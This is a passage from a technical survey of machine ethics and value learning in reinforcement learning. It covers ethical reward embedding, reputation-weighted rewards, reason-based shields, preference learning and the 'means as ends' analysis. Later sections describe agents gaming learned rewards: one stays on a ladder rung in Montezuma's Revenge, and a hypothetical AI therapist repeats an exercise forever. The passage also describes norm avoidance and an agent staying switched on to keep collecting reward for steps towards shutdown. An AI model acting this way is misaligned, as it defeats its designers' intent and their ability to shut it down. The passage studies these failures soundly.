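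Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, start with three rewards. R₀ is for the agent's own task, R_N is negative when the agent violates a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is *ethical* if it has the highest possible expected returns for both R_N and R_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest task return of any ethical policy. The problem is to find a weight w such that every policy that is optimal for the single reward

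R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal.

They prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. To see why, compare an ethical-optimal policy π* with an unethical policy π′. Let V₀ be a policy's task return and V_e its combined return for R_N and R_E. Since π* has the higher V_e, it beats π′ once

w > (V₀(π′) − V₀(π*)) / (V_e(π*) − V_e(π′))

A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that make a definite choice in each state, so one of these thresholds is the largest. Any weight above it makes π* better than all the unethical policies.

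The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are optimal for some positive w, using a version of value iteration that handles several rewards at once.
2. Select the ones with the highest returns for R_N and R_E.
3. Calculate the weight above which these policies beat the others from every state, and choose a slightly larger one.

The researchers illustrate the algorithm with an agent that finds garbage in its path. It gets 20 for being at its destination and −1 at every other step. Throwing the garbage at another agent scores −10 for R_N, and putting it in the bin scores 10 for R_E. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

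| Policy | Task return | Return for R_N | Return for R_E | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Moves it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 and above |

The policy that uses the bin scores higher than the policy that throws the garbage once w exceeds (4.67 − 0.59)/12.4 = 0.33, and higher than the policy that only avoids hitting anyone once w exceeds (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7. The algorithm therefore needs a weight just above 0.7, such as 0.71. An agent trained in the resulting environment learned to put the garbage in the bin on its way.

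The guarantee holds only for the rewards and transitions that the designer used to calculate the weight. If someone later doubled the task rewards, the policy with the bin would score 1.18 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.88 and the policy that only avoids hitting anyone would score 4.54, so the agent would not put the garbage in the bin. Even when the rewards and transitions stay the same, the method has the usual drawback of a strict priority order, which is that a slight ethical gain outweighs any loss on the task.

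*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several values ranked by priority. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that values safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement stands for the vehicle's own task. The vehicle's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

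The first step of the original algorithm is impractical in large environments. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replace it with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to approximate good policies. They train a group of agents to put ethics strictly before their own tasks, then use a binary search to find the lowest weight that makes this behaviour worthwhile. The weight has to be low because a very large one can stop the agents from learning their tasks. The method worked in a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, where the agents learned to keep the whole group alive.

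Its guarantee is weaker, however. With several agents, the target is an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues require only that at least one equilibrium be ethical, so the agents could settle into one that isn't. Deep reinforcement learning also may not find an equilibrium.

### Reputation as a multiplier

Some norms are too informal to write down as limits. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of norms. Written rules about safety and law determine which actions are permitted. If the agent chooses any other action, the system carries out the closest permitted one. Social norms come from a model trained on examples of human behaviour. The agent may break these, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1.

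At each step, the system measures how well the action complies with each set of norms on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes the lower result, δ, and updates the reputation:

w ← min{w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ}

A violation lowers the reputation to δ immediately, while good behaviour restores it gradually, and faster when α is larger. The system then multiplies positive task rewards by w and negative ones by 2 − w. When an agent's reputation is 0, it therefore receives no positive rewards and its negative rewards double.

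In a small grid world, the agent gets 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for each other step, and a social norm forbids walking on the lawn. Varys and colleagues calculated the expected returns of three paths:

| α | Steps to regain full reputation | Most direct path, over the lawn | Path with a lesser violation | Path around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
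| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With α = 10, the agent can walk on the lawn and regain its full reputation just in time for the reward at the goal, so it loses only a few points. Avoiding the lawn becomes the best choice only when recovery takes long enough to reduce that reward too. The penalty for a violation therefore depends on which task rewards come soon afterwards, as well as on how serious the violation is. This is strange for a moral penalty, and an agent could exploit it by breaking norms when only small task rewards are coming soon.

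Varys and colleagues also simulated a car crossing a busy junction. The written rules covered speed limits and priority, and the social norms covered acceleration. The training data came from simulated human drivers, who took between 217 and 225 time steps to cross. The HAVA car took about 200 steps with α = 10 or α = 0.5, but an average of 225 with α = 0.1. A car given only the written rules accelerated abruptly and took about 150 steps. A car given only the social norms took about 160 steps because it drove through the junction without giving way.

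These results show that the social norms make the car drive more like the simulated drivers. They are weaker evidence that reputation makes the car safe. The full system replaces any action that breaks a written rule, whatever the car's reputation, and the researchers switched this protection off for the car with only social norms. The HAVA car's behaviour did not differ significantly from the simulated drivers' (p = 0.42), but the researchers had already lowered α until it matched theirs.

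### Filtering actions by reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the robot could knock them off, and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot helps. Dargasz gives the robot rules that derive obligations from facts. If someone is on the bridge, that is a reason not to push them, and if someone is in the water, that is a reason to rescue them. A priority order determines which obligation takes precedence when the robot can't fulfil both.

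The robot learns the rules and priorities from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge says it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the missing rule. No one has to decide how many points a rescue is worth compared with a delivery.

To follow a prohibition, the robot can use a *shield*, a component that blocks any action that would violate the prohibition. The delivery policy then chooses among the remaining actions. A rescue takes many steps and needs its own plan, so a shield isn't enough. The robot uses a separately trained neural network for the rescue, then returns to its delivery.

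Dargasz built a prototype that learned such reasons and followed them in simulated bridge worlds. The same rules apply on a new bridge, whereas a weight from ethical embedding may need recalculating. The rules also explain the robot's actions better. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that an agent trained on rewards can justify its decisions only by saying that they maximised its reward, which is uninformative. Reasons of this type don't account for consequences and their probabilities, a weakness Dargasz discusses. A person on the bridge may provide the same reason whether the robot is almost certain or very unlikely to knock them off.

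Exceptions to norms create another problem, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls *norm avoidance*. If a norm stops applying in certain circumstances, a learning agent may bring about those circumstances. For example, a robot that may leave the footpath only when something blocks the path could learn to push a box onto it. The robot could then leave the path without technically violating the norm, so counting violations would not reveal the problem.

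### When no policy is acceptable

Svegliato and colleagues call a system *unrealizable* if no policy satisfies its moral principle. The planner then returns no policy. They advise developers to reconsider the system's moral implications, and to change its model or relax the limits only if the developers judge this safe. Nashed and colleagues consider this outcome useful because it prompts developers to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. In their merging example with the added accident risk, a tolerance below 0.50 reveals a state in which every action is too dangerous. Finding such a state helps developers before they deploy the car, but a car already in traffic has to do something, so it needs a separate plan for emergencies.

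Act utilitarianism never has this problem, because some action always leads to the highest total welfare. But it sets no limit on how bad that action may be for any one person.

Ethical embedding loses its guarantee when no ethical policy exists. Suppose the robot on the bridge can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else into the water. No policy then maximises both the return for praiseworthy acts and the return for obeying norms. If a designer uses a large weight anyway, what the agent learns to do depends on whether the reward for the rescue is larger than the penalty for the push. The designer still has the kind of trade-off they wanted to avoid, but between two parts of the ethical reward.

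HAVA always breaks its social norms when they conflict with its written rules. This works only if the written rules permit at least one action. Dargasz's robot follows its priority order, so it pushes the person off the bridge if rescue ranks higher. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable. Alcaraz's system builds on an earlier design, *Jiminy*, that handles dilemmas in which every action breaks some norm. It compares arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, to decide which action the agent should take.

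## Learning value scores and priorities from people

A designer can try to learn scores and weights from people instead of writing them by hand. This involves two tasks, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call *value grounding learning* and *value system identification*. The first is to learn the grounding, or how far each state or action promotes each value. The second is to learn how much weight each person gives to each value.

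Learning value scores and learning priorities require different evidence. A driver's choice of the highway doesn't show whether the driver cares about sustainability, or cares about comfort and finds highways comfortable. To learn what comfort means, an algorithm needs judgements about comfort alone. Once it has a meaning for each value, it can infer from overall choices how the driver weighs them. A designer could also get these meanings from a questionnaire and learn only the weights from behaviour.

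An algorithm could learn a single reward that reproduces what a person does, without learning value scores or priorities. But then nobody could explain the agent's behaviour in terms of values, or compare one person's priorities with another's.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward. The algorithm assumes that the person is maximising the expected return for some unknown reward, and searches for a reward whose best policy matches the person's behaviour.

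Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of someone who can choose a, b or c and always chooses a. Any reward that ranks a first fits these choices, whether it ranks b above c or c above b. If a later becomes unavailable, an agent with the learned reward may choose the option the person likes least.

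Many different weights can also explain the same choices. In the example with two car routes, a traveller who always takes the highway must give efficiency less than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability, in the units of that example. Ratios of 2 and 0.1 both fit. The algorithm needs to see choices between routes with other trade-offs, because seeing the same choice again would not narrow the range.

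### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons can cover options that a person would never choose. The algorithm presents two trajectories and asks which one better promotes a certain value. To connect the answers to scores, researchers often use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If A_v(τ) is the total score of trajectory τ for value v, the probability that someone prefers τ to τ′ is

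P(τ ≻ τ′) = e^(A_v(τ)) / (e^(A_v(τ)) + e^(A_v(τ′)))

For sustainability, the highway scores −1.2 and the city route −2.0. The probability of preferring the highway is therefore 0.301/(0.301 + 0.135) = 0.69. If the two scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it.

The model's output is usually read as a probability, so 0.69 would mean that people pick the highway 69 times in 100. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead treat 0.69 as the answer to a single question, measuring how much more sustainable the highway is. They train a neural network to score each step of a trajectory, and adjust it until the total scores give the right number for each pair of trajectories.

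Degrees of preference matter because the agent will later trade one value against another. Suppose the network gave the highway −1.9 for sustainability instead of −1.2. It would still rank the two routes correctly on that value. But a traveller with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability would now get −6.1 for the highway and −5.6 for the city route, and would wrongly choose the city route. If the answer were only "the highway is better", training might never correct the mistake, whereas an answer of 0.69 pushes the difference between the routes' sustainability scores back towards 0.8.

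Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a perfect fit recovers the total score of every compared trajectory, up to a constant added to all the scores. This constant does not change their ranking. The result requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the trajectories.

A constant added to every *step* is more dangerous, because it favours either longer or shorter trajectories. It cannot be detected by comparing trajectories of equal length, and every trajectory in the firefighter simulation had 50 steps. There, the researchers kept the zero point from shifting by limiting the network's output to between −1 and 1, the range of the true scores. A designer who did not know the true range could not rely on this method.

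People also cannot be expected to give an answer as precise as 0.69. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory and putting the ratings into the formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5 give 0.73. On a ten-point scale, the same judgement might be 8 and 6, which gives 0.88. The choice of rating scale therefore affects the learned scores, and through them the weights that best fit a person's behaviour.

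### Recovering the values of simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both tasks in their two simulations, Firefighters and Roadworld. They had written the true scores themselves, so they could check what the algorithms learned.

For each value, they generated 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, and they repeated the training ten times. They then ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories using the true scores and again using the learned scores, with the same weights for both. The rankings agreed on 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs in Firefighters, depending on the weights, and on all of them in Roadworld.

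Roadworld is an easy test, which makes the perfect result there less impressive. The network received each road segment's fuel use, comfort cost and travel time, the same three numbers that define the true scores. To learn "sustainability", it only had to use the fuel number and ignore the other two. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that in such a simple case, comparisons among four well-chosen trajectories could be enough. Firefighters is a better test because its scores follow rules that combine several features.

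To learn an agent's weights, they used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Calculate the policy that these weights would produce.
3. Compare how often this policy and the agent take each action in each state.
4. Change the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat from step 2.

For example, if the agent chooses highly professional actions more often than the calculated policy does, the weight on professionalism tends to go up. The table gives some of the results, with weights in the same order as the values in the first column. The last column shows how often the true and learned value systems ranked random pairs the same way.

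| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (professionalism, proximity) | 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 99.2% |
| Firefighters | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
| Roadworld (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| Roadworld | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

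The learned weights are almost exact in Firefighters, but some are clearly wrong in Roadworld, even though the learned policies chose the same routes as the simulated drivers, apart from ties. Faster roads tend to use less fuel, so sustainability and efficiency mostly favour the same segments, and the algorithm can shift weight from one to the other without changing any route. In the last row, it assigns sustainability 15% of the total weight for a driver who doesn't care about it.

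A difference between the true and learned weights does little harm if the aim is to predict routes on the same map. It would matter if a city used the learned weights to find out whether its drivers care about emissions. It could also matter if the city opened a fast road on which drivers used a lot of fuel, because the true and learned weights might then favour different routes.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to correlation, but the way the simulated agents choose probably matters too. The drivers always took the best route, while the firefighters chose partly at random, favouring better actions. This randomness makes weights easier to learn. Suppose a traveller picks the highway with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the weighted sums. The traveller takes it on 55% of trips with weights of 2 and 1, and on 51% with weights of 2.5 and 1. Someone who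 always took the better route would take the highway every time with either set of weights. Even with random choice, it would take several hundred trips to tell 55% from 51%.

Both simulations tested the algorithm under close to ideal conditions. It had access to each agent's complete policy, which gives the exact probability of every action. With a real driver, it would have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trips. In Firefighters, the algorithm also assumed the same type of randomness that the researchers had used to generate the behaviour.

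### Groups with different priorities

Learning separate weights for every member of a society takes a lot of data, but using one set for everybody ignores differences between people. In their study of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use an algorithm that sorts people into groups, each with its own weights and policy. Everyone shares one grounding.

The comparisons are simpler than in the study of single agents. Each member of the simulated society compares two trajectories and either chooses one or reports that it is indifferent. It does this once according to its overall priorities and once for each value.

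Three measures describe how well the result fits:

- *Representativeness* is how often a group's overall ranking of two trajectories matches that of a member, averaged over all the members of the society.
- *Coherence* is how often the learned score for one value, such as comfort, ranks two trajectories as the members do on that value.
- *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar groups disagree. A low figure means that some groups are near duplicates.

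The algorithm tries to make coherence as high as possible first. It then looks for the groups that minimise (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness), which rewards an accurate fit and, to a lesser extent, distinct groups. It proceeds in six steps:

1. **Make an initial guess.** The algorithm fits score networks, groups and weights to a fixed set of comparisons until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85. It keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes changes one at random, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor grouping.
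2. **Explore.** It acts in the MDP using the weights of a randomly chosen group, and stores what happens.
3. **Ask.** At regular intervals, it asks some members of the society to compare pairs of these new trajectories.
4. **Regroup.** It moves each member to the group whose weights best predict that member's answers.
5. **Refit.** It adjusts the scores and the groups' weights so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the answers better. It also merges groups whose weights are nearly the same.
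6. **Improve the policy.** It recalculates the stored rewards using the new scores, trains the policy on them and returns to step 2.

The questions in step 3 were essential. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learned only from the fixed comparisons and then trained policies on the result. In Firefighters, its representativeness was fairly high, at 0.915, but its policies performed very poorly. At worst, they scored about 47 points less than the best policy, in a task where the best policies total roughly 4 to 7.5 points per value. With the full algorithm, the largest loss was 0.17. They conclude that the scores learned from fixed comparisons did not generalise to the situations the policies produced.

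The Firefighters task in this study has 400 states and five actions, and is smaller than the earlier one. Its society has 15 members, who hold five sets of weights. In the second task, a car has to balance achievement (reaching its destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). That society has 28 members with 14 sets of weights.

The main comparison is with an earlier multi-objective method, which learns scores and policies but doesn't form groups. The researchers formed groups for it by assigning each member to the best match among a set of evenly spaced weights. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds, and the algorithms had not seen the comparisons used for the test:

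| Task and measure | Fixed comparisons only | Earlier multi-objective method | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters:** representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Number of groups | 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 or 5 |
| **Car:** representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
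| Coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Number of groups | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 6 |

In Firefighters, the full algorithm clearly improved on the earlier method, misjudging 3.2% of the members' overall preferences compared with 7.8%. In the car task, the figures were 9.2% and 11.0%, a difference only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs, although the full algorithm used fewer groups.

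The coherence of 0.748 for comfort means that the learned score ranked about one pair in four differently from the members. Random guesses would be wrong about half the time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not explain the low figure, but all three methods did worst on comfort, so the cause may be the task more than the algorithm. Ties could be part of the cause. Two trips that avoid every bump are equally comfortable, but a neural network will rarely give them exactly the same score, and the definition of coherence can then count the difference as an error.

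Representativeness was 0.908 even though the comfort score was poor. A system can evidently predict most of people's overall choices while misjudging one of the values behind them, especially if many people give that value little weight. Good predictions don't show that the system has learned what "comfort" means. Its predictions may also be worse than average for members who care a lot about comfort.

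In Firefighters, only 47.1% of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto-efficient, though the others came close. In some runs, two groups ended up with the same policy despite having different preferences.

The greatest obstacle to using the method with people is the number of questions. In Firefighters, 11 of the 15 members each compared 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That makes about 1.3 million comparisons, or an average of 88,000 per member. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 240 hours, without counting the separate questions about each value. People could at least answer the questions, which concern only their own priorities, whereas the earlier method requires preferences under many different weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

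### Shared meanings, fixed weights and rational choices

Both studies assume that people largely agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine, but it fails in cases like the uHelp app, where two communities used "fairness" for different rules. If a society is split evenly between two views of fairness that disagree on 40% of pairs, any single score will be wrong for half the people on those pairs, so its coherence cannot exceed 0.8. A designer could not tell from the coherence alone whether people disagree or the network has learned badly. In the simulations, all members share the same true scores, so any loss of coherence must come from bad learning.

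The second assumption is that each person adds up the values using fixed, non-negative weights. Such weights cannot represent a preference for a balanced policy with returns of (4, 4) over both a policy with (10, 0) and one with (0, 10). If someone had that preference, the algorithm would still output weights, but they would predict the wrong choice.

People's priorities may also change with the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine drivers who usually favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They suggest learning separate weights for each context. Replacing the weights with a neural network would allow more complex priorities but make them much harder to interpret.

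The studies also assume that people choose rationally and that values drive their choices, with other goals only breaking ties. If a driver takes the city route every morning because their daughter's school is on the way, or because they have never heard of the highway, the algorithm would infer that they give efficiency more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. Asking people for comparisons avoids some of these errors but can introduce others, such as when people judge a short trajectory by what they expect to happen afterwards.

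Both studies use simulated people, whose answers follow exactly from scores and weights that the researchers chose. These simulated people never get tired, misunderstand a question or contradict themselves. The high accuracy shows that the algorithms can recover value systems of the assumed form, but not that human priorities have that form. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have applied a related method to real data about single decisions, but they leave tests with real data on sequences of decisions to future work.

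### Predicting the choices of 40 people

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a value-based system with human decisions. The system learns to score actions, but it asks people for their weights directly instead of learning them. It makes single choices in household situations rather than planning ahead in an MDP.

The six values are curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write situations, suggest ten actions for each and score every action from −1 to 1 on the relevant values. After an automatic check, four reviewers removed unrealistic actions and inconsistent scores. The researchers then trained a smaller network on the remaining 11,938 situations and 100,255 actions to predict the scores from text.

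When tested on recognising the values in a situation, the network came within 0.2 of the dataset's score 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the best of the four language models tested. However, GPT-4 produced both the test scores and the scores used to train the network. The result therefore shows that the network learned GPT-4's reviewed judgements, which may differ from those of the people the system is meant to serve.

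To use the system, a person rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. The system exaggerates the differences between these ratings with the formula

p′ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

so that a rating of 0.7 becomes 0.88 and a rating of 0.3 becomes 0.12. It then combines the action's score for a value, ρ, with a measure of how well the strength of that score matches the person's interest in the value:

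r = 0.7ρ + 0.3(1 − | |ρ| − p′ |)

For a value that matters greatly to the person, p′ is close to 1. Under this formula, an action that fully promotes the value gets r = 1, but an action that fully violates it gets only −0.4, because the matching term ignores the sign of ρ. A violation therefore counts less than half as much as an equally strong promotion. Someone who rates safety highly would probably want violations to count more than promotions.

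The system next adjusts the results for how relevant each value is to the situation. It then compares every pair of actions on each value, using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and weights these comparisons by p′. An action's rank depends on its average advantage over the others minus their average advantage over it.

In the human study, 40 people rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 situations. Luo and colleagues gave these ratings to the system and to several language models, and asked each to predict the rankings. They measured how often the predicted first choice matched the person's, and how much the two rankings overlapped from the top down. A random ranking would score above 50% on the overlap measure.

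| Predictor | Same first choice | Overlap of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 46.1% | 73.2% |
| ValuePilot without the adjustment for the situation | 43.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, the best language model tested | 38.0% | 69.2% |
| ValuePilot without the weights p′ in the final comparison | 31.8% | 61.1% |

Weighting the values by people's own ratings raised the share of correct first choices by 14 percentage points (first row versus last), so the ratings contain information about what people prefer. The study may overstate how informative they are, because participants rated the values first and were then asked to let those ratings guide their rankings. Choices made at home, without that instruction, might follow the ratings less closely.

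The advantage over language models is less secure. In the first version of the paper, also called *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) reported a lead of 11.4 percentage points in predicting first choices over GPT-4o mini, the best language model tested. The lead shrank to 8.1 points when the later version added GPT-5, and both systems' figures are uncertain by about 4 points. ValuePilot itself predicted people's first choice less than half the time. Its errors could come from the action scores, the stated weights or the rule that combines them, and the study does not separate these causes. Asking the same participants to score the actions would help, because the researchers could then use each person's own interpretation of each value instead of GPT-4's.

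## Rewarding a means as if it were an end

People want some states for their own sake and others for what they lead to. A designer who sets a state's reward R to its expected return V makes the agent treat a means as an end.

Sam's weekends are a mild example. Suppose Sam's rewards were the expected returns under the best policy, 35.71 for a healthy weekend and 23.81 for a sick one. Partying and relaxing would then give the same immediate reward, and relaxing makes health more likely, so the best policy for these rewards would be to relax every weekend. Sam valued health largely because it made good parties possible, but would now give up parties to stay healthy. Under the true scores, this policy has an expected return of 32.81 from the healthy state, 8% less than the original best policy.

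*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment in which mixing a small amount of expected return into the reward leads an agent to the worst possible behaviour.

### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. Let r⋆ be the best average that any policy can achieve. The expected return of a state then becomes a relative one, which adds up how far each later reward is above or below r⋆:

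V⋆(s) = E[ (r(s₀) − r⋆) + (r(s₁) − r⋆) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following the best policy.

(Strictly, it is the limit of the discounted sum as γ approaches 1.) A proxy score r̂ *conflates* reward and expected return if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with 0 < β ≤ 1, such that for every state

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V⋆(s)

The number β is the *degree of conflation*. When β is close to 0, r̂ is nearly correct, and when β is 1, r̂ ranks policies exactly as V⋆ would if V⋆ were the reward. The definition includes c and k because multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

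The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the middle state with probability ε | Remains there |
| Middle | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains there |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The middle state is only a means, since it gives a reward of −1 and is useful only as a route to the goal. Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, an average of 19/17 ≈ 1.12 per step. This is the best policy, and the worst is to stay in the middle state, which averages −1.

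Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the middle state a score of x. Staying there averages x, while always moving averages (x + 20)/17. Staying looks better once

x > (x + 20)/17, or x > 1.25.

A score of 1.25 is a sixteenth of the score for the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step. If the score is any higher, the agent stays in the middle state forever and its true average is −1.

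To find the degree of conflation that has this effect, one needs V⋆. It satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, V⋆(s) = r(s) − r⋆ + (the average V⋆ of the next state). Only differences matter, so let V⋆(common) = 0. For the common state, the equation gives

0 = 0 − 19/17 + (1/15) V⋆(middle), so V⋆(middle) = 285/17 = 16.76.

For the middle state it gives

16.76 = −1 − 1.12 + V⋆(goal), so V⋆(goal) = 321/17 = 18.88.

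Mixing these numbers with the true rewards, with c = 1 and k = 0, produces the proxy scores:

- r̂(common) = 0
- r̂(middle) = −(1 − β) + 16.76β = −1 + 17.76β
- r̂(goal) = 20(1 − β) + 18.88β = 20 − 1.12β

Staying in the middle state beats always moving when r̂(middle) > (r̂(middle) + r̂(goal))/17, which simplifies to r̂(middle) > r̂(goal)/16. Therefore

−1 + 17.76β > 1.25 − 0.07β, or β > 0.126.

The change is abrupt. At β = 0.12 the agent still follows the best policy, and at β = 0.13 it follows the worst.

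Marklund and colleagues prove that no degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in every version of the example. Whatever β is, the agent stays in the middle state if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, but much less extreme numbers will do:

| M | ε | Best average | Middle score above which the agent stays, if the others are correct | β above which the agent stays |
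|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.126 |
| 1,000 | 1/15 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 1/1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Conflation gives the middle state a score of roughly βM − 1, while always moving earns roughly εM per step. The threshold for β is therefore about ε + 1/M, which is tiny only when the goal is both very valuable and very hard to reach again.

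### How comparisons produce the error

An algorithm that learns a reward from people's choices can learn something close to V⋆, even though few designers would deliberately use V⋆ as a reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone comparing two clips of chess games. Even if that person cares only about winning, they may prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes winning more likely.

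The usual learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards inside each clip, and fits scores to their choices with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people instead judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the reward collected along the way plus the expected return of the state in which the clip ends. In the three-state example, two clips might start in the common state, with one staying there and the other reaching the middle state. Their bootstrapped returns are 0 and 16.76, so the person picks the second clip. The algorithm doesn't account for anything after the clip, so it assigns reward to the middle state itself.

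Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data from one-step comparisons like this, the learned scores equal the expected returns plus a constant if a chain of comparisons links all the states. Here the scores would be 0, 16.76 and 18.88. An agent that stays in the middle state would then collect 16.76 per step, while one that keeps moving would collect 2.10. With ε = 1/15, staying scores higher than moving for any M above 1.08.

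Nobody could measure 16.76 in practice, because a person who chooses according to the model would pick the other clip only once in 19 million comparisons. The exact figure hardly matters, though, because if the algorithm learns the difference between the goal and the middle state correctly, the agent will stay even if the middle state scores only 0.14 above the common state. People who preferred the middle state in 54% of comparisons would produce that 0.14 gap. Longer clips contain more of the true rewards, so the learned score becomes a blend of reward and expected return.

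*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that inferring a reward from behaviour carries a similar risk. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. An algorithm that watches her might infer that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. It would then have no reason to offer her any other protection from the flu, and could not predict how she would feel about a vaccine that had stopped working.

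### The agent on the ladder

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the game's score. A neural network learned a reward from comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, and the agents also had recordings of expert play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for being in a state from which it could reach the key.

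The ladder illustrates the behaviour well, but it is weaker evidence that people's expectations cause it. In most of the runs, a program compared the clips using the game's true score, and in other runs contractors compared them under instructions to judge only the outcome they could see. The error can also arise without people's expectations. If clips that end with the key keep winning comparisons, the network may learn to assign reward to the rung that appears just before the key. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploits only when an agent trained without fresh feedback, which suggests that new comparisons can correct the mistake once the agent starts to exploit it.

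Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm in environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high expected return and are easy to visit often, but their reward is well below average.

Sam's weekends meet neither condition. Sam can go to a party every healthy weekend, and healthy weekends score well, so treating health as an end lowers the score by only 8%.

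A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder would meet both conditions. Patients in treatment often practice resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist trained on comparisons between professional transcripts might learn to value these short abstentions. Because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, the AI would earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues note that a provider would soon notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on some other intermediate step.

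An agent might avoid being switched off for an unusual reason. If people want it to shut down, each step towards shutdown has a high expected return. An agent rewarded for those steps could keep itself running to repeat them.

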